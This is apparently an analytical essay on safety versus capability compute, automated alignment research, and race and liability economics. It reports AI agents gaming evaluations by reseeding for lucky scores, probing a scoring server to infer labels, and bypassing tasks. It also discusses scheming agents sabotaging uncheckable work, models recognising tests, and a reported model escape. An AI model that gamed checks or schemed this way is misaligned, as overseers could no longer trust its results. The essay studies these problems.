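The example also makes assumptions that favour agents. It ignores duplicated work and assumes that agents can do the whole job, when they may be able to do only part of it. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and Kwa calculates that if coding was half of their work, this made them about 2.8 times as productive overall. That estimate doesn't adjust for wordier code or for code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. If agents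 do half of the labour in the worked example and people do the rest, the tenfold price cut raises capability output only 1.9-fold and safety output 2.5-fold.

### Can safety research absorb more chips?

A common argument against giving safety research more compute is that the field lacks people and good ideas, not chips. Some evidence supports this. Automated safety researchers in an Anthropic experiment used only about $18,000 of compute over 800 hours, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic's safety compute for the first half of 2026, as estimated earlier, would be enough for roughly 18,000 to 22,000 projects of that size, and it is doubtful that anyone has identified that many worth doing.

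Other safety work uses a great deal of compute. To find out whether a change to the training process stops a model from cheating, researchers have to train the model with the change and usually without it. Tests of safety and security changes took up most of OpenAI's reinforcement learning on Astra in the weeks after the July compromise. Monitoring also uses chips for as long as the agents run, so it needs more chips as the number of agents grows, even if few people work on the monitor.

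How much compute safety experiments need depends largely on whether results from small models carry over to large ones. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, a lab that can extrapolate from runs a thousandth the size of a frontier run can do a thousand experiments with the compute of one frontier run. Extrapolation may work less well for safety than for capability. A small model's test scores often predict a larger model's scores fairly well, but a small model may be unable to hide its reasoning from a monitor, so researchers can't use it to learn whether a larger model would. Researchers studying that kind of behaviour need access to the most capable models, and for some questions they need to train them.

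Small compute budgets are also less useful when experiments are large. Suppose a company has 100 units of research compute and a near-frontier training run takes 20. A safety share of 6 percent covers less than a third of one run. Raising the share to 8 percent still wouldn't be enough for a run, but 20 percent would.

If safety research is mainly short of labour that agents can supply, that shortage is now a reason to give it more compute, though it used to be a reason not to. A safety team that had no use for more chips in 2023 could now run agents on them, and its chips become more valuable as agents get cheaper.

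More chips help much less if safety research is short of judgement that agents lack. There is some reason to worry about this, since one Anthropic researcher told METR that they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", a remark Barlark repeats. Suppose safety output depends equally on human judgement and on everything chips can provide, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5 between them. Doubling the chips then raises output by a third, and no number of chips can more than double it. In that case, hiring and training people should come before giving safety a larger share of compute.

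If safety research needs large experiments, a larger share of compute is worth having even without better agents. Its labour exponent would then be closer to 0.55 than to 0.8, so cheaper agents would add less, but the extra compute would allow tests that no amount of agent labour can replace. Some safety teams could probably use ten times their compute tomorrow, while others would leave it idle, and the average safety share is little help in identifying which teams are which.

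Even if cheaper agents help safety research more than capability research, safety should not necessarily get a larger share of compute. The toy company from earlier valued each use of compute at a weight times the square root of its results, and gave safety 10 percent. If agents raise safety output per chip 6.3-fold and capability output per chip 3.5-fold, the company's best safety share rises to about 17 percent. With society's higher weight on safety, the best share rises from 31 to 44 percent. But if value grew with the logarithm of results, so that extra results lost their value faster, the company's best safety share would stay the same however much agents raised output per chip. And if safety work were a fixed list of tests, the team could finish it with fewer chips.

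## Can AI agents do alignment research as well as capability research?

In the worked example, cheaper agents helped safety research more than capability research, but the example assumed that agents do both equally well. That assumption may be wrong, because capability research is usually easier to score. An agent that changes a training method can run the new model on a coding benchmark and have a result within hours. An agent studying whether a model would deceive its developers in a real emergency has no comparable score.

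How easily work can be checked affects how compute is divided. Developers can train agents directly on tasks that a program can grade, so agents get good at those tasks sooner. Managers with spare chips also have reason to assign agents to work that people can check quickly, because they can't tell how much an unchecked result is worth.

Suppose, in the Cobb-Douglas example, that agents can do all the labour in capability research but only a fraction f of the labour in safety research, and people do the rest. When agents become ten times cheaper, capability output rises by a factor of 10^0.55 and safety output by a factor of 10^(0.8f). As a rough estimate, safety therefore keeps its advantage only if f is above 0.55/0.8, or about 69 percent.

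### Nine agents and an open safety problem

The most striking result in favour of agents comes from a 2026 Anthropic experiment. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents the open problem of how to train a strong model using only supervision from a weaker one. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise models smarter than themselves.

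The weak teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters (its internal numbers), and the strong student had 4 billion. The main task was to judge which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Wen and colleagues measured success by the "performance gap recovered":

PGR = (student's score − weak teacher's score) / (student's score if trained on correct labels − weak teacher's score).

If the teacher scores 60 percent and the student would reach 80 percent with correct labels, a student that reaches 75 percent has a PGR of 0.75.

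Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* reports that two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 at best. The agents, which proposed their own ideas, ran experiments and shared findings on a forum, reached 0.97 in five further days. Their work took 800 agent-hours and cost $18,000, or about $22 per agent-hour.

The comparison favored the agents. The researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents started with the code for those methods and could invent new ones. The agents could also submit answers to the scoring server without limit, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test. People gave each agent a different research direction, and without that the agents converged on a few ideas and made slower progress.

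The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. Some retrained the same model from many random starting points and kept the version that happened to score best. Others changed a single answer, resubmitted and used the change in score to work out the correct label. In a task about judging code, agents ran the programs, which made both the teacher and the student unnecessary. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the cap was very strict, around ten submissions across hundreds of hours of work.

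The results only partly carried over to other settings. Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' methods to checking mathematical answers and code. The best method worked on both, but the other worked only on mathematics. They then tried a method with a PGR of 0.78 on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, and gained half a percentage point, which was within the noise. They suspect they set up this test badly, because they tried only one way of getting the larger model's own judgements.

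The 0.97 result is good evidence that agents can raise a score on a safety problem quickly and cheaply, but much weaker evidence that they found a general way for weak supervisors to train strong models.

### Fixing failures that already have benchmarks

A follow-up in August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, dealt better with overfitting. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents work on ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules). For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a training method that improved a small open model's scores on several benchmarks. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers kept one benchmark secret.

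On all ten problems, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on the secret benchmark. The gains also held up on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in technical safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the problems. They had up to eight hours for the work. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which were probably lucky. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference.

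The agents were cheap to run. Model use cost about $4 an hour per agent, so a full run of five agents cost at most $960, plus the cost of one graphics chip per agent for training. Eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200.

One experiment was closer to how a company might use AI agents for alignment research. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Training on this data raised the early version's score to 65 percent on Petri, an automated audit in which one model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour. The released Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, scores 72 percent. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same audit score, so the comparison probably overstates how well it did.

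The methods that improved safety may also have reduced some capabilities. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. These methods still passed the researchers' check for lost capability because it used so few test questions that it reliably caught only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. A separate monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4 percent) as cheating, mostly for rerunning the same model to get a luckier score. The researchers did not report any of those 39 as successes.

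A later version of the paper has a more modest title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). It notes that nobody tested whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. This is a serious gap, since a company would do that training next to make the model more capable. Chen and colleagues also expect that some harder failures will appear only when agents work for days at a time. Each experiment would then take much longer, and alignment might improve more slowly than capability.

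### Which areas will speed up first?

In *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, Wehner forecasts that most areas of capability research will become ten times faster before safety research does. A tenfold speed-up means a field makes as much progress in one year as it would in ten years with its current tools.

Wehner rated five safety areas and five capability areas from 1 to 10 on seven factors, where a higher rating means AI can speed up the area more easily. He combined his own ratings with those of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, weighting his own to the chatbots' at 5 to 3. The averages below come from his ratings for each area.

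| Factor | Weight | Safety average | Capability average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Engineering rather than new insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Existing papers and code to learn from | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| Clear feedback on success | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Short of labour rather than compute | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Low risk of sabotage by the AI itself | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Companies' incentive to automate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |

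An area's overall score is the weighted average of its seven ratings:

| Safety area | Score | Capability area | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 5.93 | Agent scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and act) | 7.35 |
| AI control (limiting the harm an untrustworthy model can do) | 5.78 | Training and inference efficiency | 7.09 |
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 5.53 | Data generation | 6.22 |
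| Scalable oversight (using AI to help people supervise AI) | 4.76 | Post-training (refining a model after its main training) | 6.21 |
| Alignment theory | 4.04 | Algorithms for pre-training (the main training on large amounts of text) | 5.37 |
| **Average** | **5.21** | **Average** | **6.45** |

Four of the five capability areas rank above every safety area. The exception is pre-training, where Wehner thinks a lack of compute slows progress more than a lack of labour does.

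The forecast depends mostly on two factors with opposite effects. Capability research has much clearer feedback, while safety research has a greater shortage of labour and so has more to gain from agents. Giving feedback no weight would shrink the gap between the averages from 1.24 points to 0.08, while giving the labour factor no weight would widen it to 3.2.

Wehner spent about a week on the forecast and asks readers to take it lightly. He is unsure of the weights and the ratings, and he thinks a big advance in AI could speed up every area at almost the same time. The model also leaves out how easily agents can work in parallel, where people would still slow the work down, the effects of partial automation, and whether researchers would change fields. A reader pointed out that past capability breakthroughs took real insight, and Wehner agreed that the forecast matters much less if progress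 comes from a new approach to AI.

The scores also don't show how long capability research would be ahead. A one-point lead might mean a few weeks or several years. The five safety areas don't include the work that Chen and colleagues automated, which was training models out of known bad behaviors. Its results can be scored clearly and it closely resembles ordinary post-training, so it would probably rank higher than any of the five.

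### Checking the work or checking the worker

Alignment research varies a lot in how easy it is to check, but Wehner's feedback factor treats all work in an area the same. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith says research can be judged by examining the output (reading the argument or repeating the experiment) or the process that produced it. For example, a business owner who can't follow an accountant's tax calculations may still trust them if the accountant got simpler returns right and has no reason to cheat.

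How well people can judge the output depends on the kind of research:

- **"Number go up".** Someone has chosen a measure, and the researcher tries to improve it. Much capability research works this way, and so did both Anthropic experiments.
- **"Normal science".** Researchers run experiments and argue about what the results mean, but their explanations make predictions that others can test. Carlsmith puts a lot of alignment research here, such as studies of what makes a model pretend to share its developers' aims.
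- **Conceptual research.** No experiment or proof can settle the matter in time, so people can only think and argue about it. Examples include deciding which dangers to worry about and whether a collection of evidence shows that a model is safe.

Carlsmith worries most about conceptual research, because people have a poor record of agreeing on what is right in fields like philosophy and forecasting the distant future. An agent could tell reviewers what they want to hear, or reviewers might not know how to judge its work.

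Checking the process can help, for instance by testing an agent on problems with known answers and then trusting it on somewhat harder ones. But this fails if the agent is scheming, meaning it hides its real aims to gain power. Such an agent could do honest work whenever people can check it and sabotage the rest. It could also withhold good ideas, and no review of its finished work would reveal them.

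Even when an alignment problem has a score, choosing the score takes conceptual work, as Cotton-Barratt points out in *Three types of automated alignment work* (2026). In Anthropic's experiments, people had already decided what to measure. Cotton-Barratt expects agents to take over alignment experiments at about the same time as capability experiments. In March 2026, Africa predicted in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that AI would soon do nearly all well-specified technical work, but that over the next 18 months it would only make people about twice as productive at turning vague worries into precise questions.

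Safety scores can also mislead because a model may recognise that it is being tested, and it might behave well only while someone is grading it. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, cites Anthropic's tests of its Mythos model, where probes of the model's internals found signs that it recognised an evaluation in 29 percent of transcripts, though it mentioned this in only about 1 percent. By contrast, a model can't fake the ability to solve a hard programming problem.

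### When many good results add up to a bad conclusion

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, argues that a company could be badly wrong about whether its next model is safe even if its agents got every experiment right. The company has to combine many pieces of evidence into one judgement, and those pieces may share a hidden flaw, especially if copies of the same agent produced them all.

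Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose a company initially sees a 50 percent chance that its new model is scheming, then gets ten reassuring studies. If the studies are independent and each halves the odds, the chance falls to about 0.1 percent. But if there is a 10 percent chance that all ten rely on the same false assumption and so provide no evidence, the chance of scheming is about 5 percent, roughly fifty times higher. A thousand more studies with the same assumption would barely reduce it.

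Bowkis and colleagues also expect agents' errors to be harder to catch than human ones. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. In most fields, later experiments or failures in practice would eventually expose these mistakes, but in alignment that might not happen until a company has released a dangerous model.

Chen and colleagues reply that their tasks avoid this problem because benchmarks, rather than people's opinions, determine whether a method works. That seems true of reducing a known kind of sycophancy, but not of deciding whether a model that passes all ten sets of benchmarks is safe to release.

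### Research that looked better than it was

Tests on open-ended research give some idea of what goes wrong when agents have no score to work toward. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

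The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, relied on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. When AI reviewers pointed out problems, the agents mostly added caveats. They also spent less than half of their budget for model use, so more compute probably wouldn't have gotten the papers accepted.

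This was a test of AI research in general, and capability research needs good judgement too, so it doesn't show that agents are worse at safety research. It shows only that they struggled when nobody had reduced the question to a score. Two papers are also a tiny sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways when one question was rerun with it, but Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, which may do better.

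Other studies found similar problems. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a test in which only 10 of 37 machine-written papers passed automated review, and human reviewers found made-up or unsupported claims among the accepted papers. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) covers 100 research tasks and finds that many failures happen when agents check their own work. One such failure appeared in 82.5 percent of the analyses. Scoring only the final result often misses these failures, which is a reason to keep an agent's code and logs and have someone review them.

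### Reasons for optimism

Carlsmith still thinks there is "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely. Much of this research is normal science. Researchers can examine an AI model far more freely than biologists can examine a brain, and can repeat an experiment thousands of times at computer speed, often with less compute than a capability experiment needs.

He also expects commercial pressure to help. Companies want agents that can design products or look for new medicines, and this work is hard to score too. Better ways of checking it would probably help alignment research as well, though they might come too late if companies automate capability research first. Research at the level of the best human experts would be enough to speed up the field, and people have a much better chance of checking that than superhuman research.

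Most importantly, agents can run experiments on how to check other agents. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in arguments and measure whether people find more of them with AI help. The results are easy to score, even though the quality of the arguments may not be. If this work succeeds, people could trust agents with more conceptual research, which would raise the fraction f of safety labour that agents can do.

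Carlsmith thinks scheming makes this harder but not hopeless. In his 2025 essay, he considered it quite unlikely that the models of the time were scheming. If later models were scheming, he would first look for another plan. If there were none, he thinks people could still use the models for experiments that others can check thoroughly, although he considers this very dangerous.

In a comment on the LessWrong version of *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith agrees it is "very possible that capabilities research is inherently easier to automate". He also warns that the plan to automate alignment research could fail simply because companies give it too little compute, staff or time. Extra compute for agents will probably help most on safety problems that already have a trustworthy test. For other problems, someone has to build the test first, and for now that mostly takes experienced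 people.

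## Why might a company spend less on safety than society would want?

Agents can only do alignment research if a company gives them chips, and Carlsmith warns that companies may give them too few. The company in the earlier toy example valued safety results half as highly as society did, but that number was invented. The real gap probably depends on the kind of harm. It may be small for a chatbot that makes up refund policies, because customers complain and leave, but it could be more than tenfold for a disaster that would bankrupt the company many times over.

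### Harm to outsiders

Customers can refuse to buy an unsafe product, but the product can also harm people who never dealt with the company. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil, a law professor, describes AI risk as an externality, meaning a harm to third parties. If a criminal uses an AI agent to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients suffer even though they never bought anything from the agent's developer. The developer has a financial reason to prevent the attack only if someone can make it pay for the harm.

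A company doesn't capture all the benefits of its products either, and this pushes the other way. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study when a single company would release a new AI system. Its incentives match society's if

harm to others / harm the company pays for = customers' gain / company's profit,

where customers' gain is the value they get beyond the price.

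Suppose a new model would earn its developer $10 billion and give customers another $10 billion of value if it is safe. If it is unsafe, it causes $100 billion of harm, of which the developer pays $20 billion. Ignoring what the developer could learn by waiting, it gains from a release if the chance that the model is unsafe is below 1/3. Society gains only if that chance is below 1/6. If customers gained $40 billion instead of $10 billion, society's threshold would also be 1/3, and the developer would make the right choice even though it pays for only a fifth of the harm.

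The two ratios could well be similar for ordinary failures, but that seems very unlikely for catastrophes, because the harm can keep growing after the company has run out of money.

### A company can lose only what it has

*AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) gives a numerical example of this limit. In the example, an AI company is worth $800 billion, and its model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $5 trillion of harm. Avoiding that risk is worth $5 trillion / 10,000 = $500 million to society. But much of the company's value is goodwill, so Baker assumes that it would go bankrupt after losing $400 billion. Claims above that amount make no difference to its owners, so avoiding the risk is worth only $400 billion / 10,000 = $40 million to them.

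The limit matters only for very large disasters. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, mentions two for scale: Hurricane Katrina, which caused about $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. With Baker's company and the same 1 in 10,000 chance, the values are:

| Harm | Value to society of avoiding the risk | Value to the company | Company's share |
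|---|---|---|---|
| $125 billion | $12.5 million | $12.5 million | 100% |
| $5 trillion | $500 million | $40 million | 8% |
| $16 trillion | $1.6 billion | $40 million | 2.5% |

The values in the table are for a company that expects courts to make it pay for all the harm it causes, up to what it can afford. If it expected to escape liability half the time, the values would fall by half.

An incentive that is 12.5 times too small doesn't mean that spending is 12.5 times too small. Baker also tries a version in which safety spending has diminishing returns, and the results fit a rule where every $20 million cuts the risk to a tenth. The company then minimises its spending x plus its remaining expected loss, in millions of dollars:

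x + 40 × 10^(−x/20).

The company stops spending on safety when another dollar would save it less than a dollar, which happens at $13.3 million. Replacing 40 with 500 gives the $35.2 million society would want it to spend, about 2.6 times as much. The remaining expected harm is about $109 million at the company's level of spending and $8.7 million at society's, a 12.5-fold difference.

If the chance of disaster were 1 in 100,000, the first dollar the company spent on safety would reduce its expected losses by only 46 cents, so it would spend nothing, while society would still want it to spend about $15 million. The decay rule is an assumption, and nobody knows how quickly spending reduces this sort of risk. But if returns diminish in roughly this way, the liability limit matters most for disasters that seem too unlikely to worry about.

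In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) doubts that limited ability to pay is the main problem. Trout works at a company that insures AI risks and had earlier argued the opposite. He asked whether AI companies could survive a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. In mid-2025 Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions, so they clearly could, but several startups probably couldn't. His figures, which value Anthropic at about $60 billion, are out of date. The growth since then strengthens his point about a $20 billion loss, but not about a $5 trillion one.

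Trout also thinks Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. This is only an intuition, but a reasonable one. Founders care about future profits and their place in history as well as the balance sheet, and a disaster bad enough to make liability meaningless might kill them too. A calculation that counts only money probably understates how much they want to avoid such a disaster.

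Insurance could encourage safety spending, because insurers have reason to charge careless companies more. But insurers often doubt they can cover large AI losses, according to EconoFact, because they have little data on such incidents and fear very high costs. Existing policies almost always exclude war-like acts and failures of critical infrastructure, so few AI companies pay a premium that rises with the risk of catastrophe. AI companies may also expect the government to pay for part of the emergency response.

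### Safety findings are easy to share and hard to sell

Suppose a new test for hidden aims in AI models costs $30 million to develop. It would save each of five AI companies $10 million in expected losses and save everyone else $100 million. The test is worth $150 million in total, but no company would spend $30 million on its own to save itself $10 million. A company could cover the cost by selling the test to the others, but once they know how it works, they can build their own.

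Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves just as much for others and it is hard to keep anyone from using it. Friedman argues that alignment tools are public goods. Any company can run a copy, and rivals can often reverse-engineer a tool after release. Trout adds that exploratory safety research has large upfront costs, which are harder to justify when others will share the results. Each company may also wait for another to go first.

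Capability research also leaks, because most of its results are ideas and code, and researchers take what they know to their next job. But a company can sell access to a stronger model without explaining how it was made. If the company keeps a safety method secret, the method protects only its own models and brings in extra revenue only if customers value the protection.

A company can still benefit from sharing its safety results. If a rival's accident would turn the public against the whole industry, the company gains when the rival uses its methods. Publishing also improves the company's reputation. These benefits give it a reason to publish findings it already has, but much less reason to fund the research when it could use someone else's.

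### Racing when everyone shares the danger

An AI company would have these incentives even without competitors. Competition adds another, because resources put into safety can't be used to reach the market first. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as humans.

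- **Players.** Several firms compete to reach AGI first.
- **Choice.** Each firm divides a limited stock of resources between speed and safety. More speed improves its chance of winning, and more safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows it down.
- **Payoffs.** Being first is very valuable if the AGI turns out to be safe. A catastrophe hurts every firm, whoever caused it.
- **Equilibrium.** Each firm chooses the best division given what the others choose, so none gains by changing its own.

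When more firms share the same total resources, they put more of the total into speed. AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Above a critical number of firms, AGI has negative expected value even for the firms developing it, but they race anyway. Dziuda explains in an account from UChicago Harris (2026) that a firm that stays out suffers the same catastrophe, so it might as well try to win.

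Some invented payoffs show how this can happen with two firms. Winning is worth 100 if the AGI is safe, and a catastrophe is worth −200 to each firm. The chance of a catastrophe is 40 percent if one firm races and 50 percent if both do. If a firm expects its rival to race, its expected payoff from staying out is 0.4 × (−200) = −80. If it joins and has an even chance of winning, its expected payoff is 0.5 × (−200) + 0.5 × 0.5 × 100 = −75. It therefore joins, even though joining raises the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points.

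If both firms stayed out, each would get zero. Neither would want to start racing, because racing alone is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20. So in this example each firm races only because it expects the other to. Friedman quotes Musk giving much the same reason for speeding up: "you can either be a spectator or a participant."

The most surprising result is that limiting resources such as compute can make AGI less safe. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few firms, it also lowers the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives, because the firms use part of the extra resources for safety. Suppose each firm has 100 units and puts 70 into speed and 30 into safety. A cap of 80 units might change this to 58 and 22, so that AGI comes later but is less safe. Above the critical number of firms, a cap makes AGI safer.

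It isn't clear which side of the cutoff today's industry is on. The model may also undervalue caps because firms choose their split only once, as Gan points out in the study of who should fund safety compute. If safety research keeps accumulating knowledge while capability research slows, the extra time has value that a one-time choice doesn't capture.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simpler model to reach a similar conclusion about the number of competitors. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI is safe with probability s. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 after a disaster. The number e, called enmity, measures how much teams mind losing.

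If no team knows any capabilities, including its own, lowering s by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The cut also makes the team's own AI more dangerous, but this matters only if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives

s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

"Racing to the Precipice" models teams that can build AI faster by skimping on safety and don't know how capable any team is, including their own. Suppose each team thinks a rival winning would be as bad as a disaster, and skipping all safety work would make up for the largest possible gap in capability. The chance of disaster is then 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. If teams mind losing half as much, the chance is zero with two teams and 60 percent with five. Adding teams makes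 each one less likely to win, so each has less to lose from making its own AI unsafe.

Unlike the 2026 model, this one doesn't include a compute budget to divide, so it can't show what a limit on compute would do. It does show that the risk can rise when teams know each other's capabilities. For two teams with μ = e = 1, it rises from 50 to 67 percent, because a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead.

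### How strong is the pull of the race?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate companies' desire to win from the fact that they share the damage. The paper models three AI companies during the takeoff period, which runs from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. When the companies race, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. If one rule set the same research share for all three in their joint interest, still ignoring losses to the public, the period would last 69 months and the chance would be about 4 percent.

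Most of the difference between what a company spends on safety and what society would want it to spend comes from the prize for arriving early. When Gan removes the prize first, more than 90 percent of the gap in risk closes, but this share depends on the order of removal. Averaged over both orders, the prize accounts for 65 percent of the gap, or 44 percent if the race instead has a 25 percent chance of catastrophe.

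These figures are much less reliable than they look. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario, then chooses how sensitive the prize is to arrival dates so that companies race at that speed. This method attributes to the contest whatever the other forces can't explain. But a company that believed the danger was small would also go fast, even without a prize. Still, the calculation shows that if the danger is really that high, sharing the damage isn't enough to make well-informed companies race this hard.

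In the same model, if every company raises its safety share from 5 to 25 percent of compute but keeps racing, the risk falls only from 75 to about 54 percent. If companies published all their capability findings immediately, they would slow to the coordinated pace, because nobody could get ahead. In practice, open releases come with delays, and companies keep much of their research private.

Competition doesn't always lead to racing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that observe each other and can change speed at any time. Safety advances at a fixed rate, and a disaster becomes possible when the leading firm gets ahead of safety. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. At intermediate risk, both racing and restraint are equilibria. When the risk is high, restraint is the only equilibrium, even though the firms care only about profit.

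Their formulas give a test of whether restraint pays off. Suppose two tied firms would increase their profits by 30 percent a year at full speed, and safety advances half as fast as the firms can. Slowing to the pace of safety then earns both firms more than racing forever if the effective risk of disaster is above 0.5 × 30 = 15 percent a year, which is a high bar. Even when the risk is higher than that, the firms may keep racing if each expects the other to.

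Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder when firms can hide new capabilities for a while. This differs from the result on information from Armstrong and colleagues because firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to what they see. In a race where everyone chooses once, knowing that a rival is close is a reason to cut corners. In a longer race, seeing what rivals are doing lets a company slow down without worrying that one is secretly speeding up. AI companies release models repeatedly, so the longer race seems more realistic, although they also hide a lot.

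Choi and colleagues find that competition can even make companies too cautious. If a rival's release would reveal whether a similar system is safe, a company may wait for the rival to take the risk. As the chance that a system is unsafe rises, the two firms in their model go from releasing too early, to waiting too long, to being right to wait. Firms are more likely to release too early when being first brings a large advantage, such as data from early users.

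### When safety pays for itself

Companies also have good commercial reasons to work on safety. A bank won't let an AI agent handle payments if the agent regularly invents account numbers. Trout argues that hallucinations (false claims presented as fact) slow the adoption of AI in high-stakes work, so a company that fixed them would have a big advantage over its rivals. Consumers can compare hallucination rates and read reviews, but business buyers often struggle to judge how a complex system will behave in their own operations.

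Incidents harm a company even when nobody sues. After its models escaped in July 2026, OpenAI paused some training and accepted the 20 percent monitoring overhead described earlier. This is fairly good evidence that an incident can move compute into safety, though OpenAI acted after the incident and partly to protect its own systems.

An accident at one company can also hurt the others. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, every American nuclear plant owner faced public and regulatory backlash. The owners set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, and their mutual insurer made membership a condition of coverage. Trout considers this an unusually effective case of self-regulation, helped by a federal regulator that could revoke licences.

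But the plant owners had shared liability for large accidents since 1975 and set up the institute only after the meltdown. When companies share a reputation, each has a reason to care about safety but may be tempted to let the others pay for it. AI companies also have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but Trout thinks it has a very long way to go before it can do the same job.

Safety work can also make a model more capable. Training on people's ratings of a model's answers began partly as a way to make AI follow human wishes, and it remains central to today's leading models because it makes them more useful. Repairing the exploitable grader described earlier also improved both safety and capability. This capability spillover gives a company an extra return on safety work, which it can capture by selling the more capable model.

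Such returns favour some safety work over the rest. Take two projects that each cost $10 million, at a company that bears 8 percent of the harm its models cause, the share in Baker's example:

| | Fix an agent that deletes customers' files | Study whether future models would hide their aims |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm avoided | $20 million | $100 million |
| Company's 8 percent share | $1.6 million | $8 million |
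| Extra revenue | $15 million | $0 |
| **Value to the company** | **$16.6 million** | **$8 million** |

The company funds the first project and turns down the second, even though the second would prevent five times as much harm. The numbers are invented, but similar choices could leave a company with a large safety budget and very little long-run alignment research.

Companies also face pressure to favor work that makes money soon. A more reliable agent can win customers this quarter, while research on models that don't exist yet may pay off in several years or never. Trout thinks startups feel this pressure most, because they lose money quickly and need fast growth to keep their investors. Falling behind a rival is a much more obvious threat to them than a rare catastrophe.

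Safety research can also speed up capability research, which offsets some of the safety benefit. If a project makes a model 10 percent less likely to cause harm at a given capability but also leads to a more dangerous model months sooner, overall risk could rise. A company would still be willing to fund the project, since it earns money from getting that model sooner.

### Evidence from the industry

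The race models rest on assumptions about what companies want and believe. None of them uses data on how safety spending changes when a new rival appears or a lead shrinks. Testing them would require several years of safety budgets from several companies, and Anthropic's published share covers only one week. The liability argument is also mostly arithmetic. A company certainly can't pay more than it has, but nobody has measured how much companies adjust their safety budgets based on what they could lose in court.

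Public statements don't settle the matter either, because companies with different motives would make much the same ones. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for slower development of the most capable models, and the heads of other leading American AI companies soon supported him. Bueno de Mesquita points out that companies caught in a race would want common rules, since rules reduce the pressure to give up safety. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics reply that such rules could mainly protect the companies already ahead.

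There is more direct evidence that companies neglect rare disasters, but it is mostly anecdotal. Trout cites reports that leading companies rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after releasing a model. OpenAI also disbanded its team working on how to control superhuman AI, the work its 20 percent compute pledge was meant to support. These cases fit the argument about long-run work well, but Trout chose them to support it, and they predate the incidents and safety measures of 2026.

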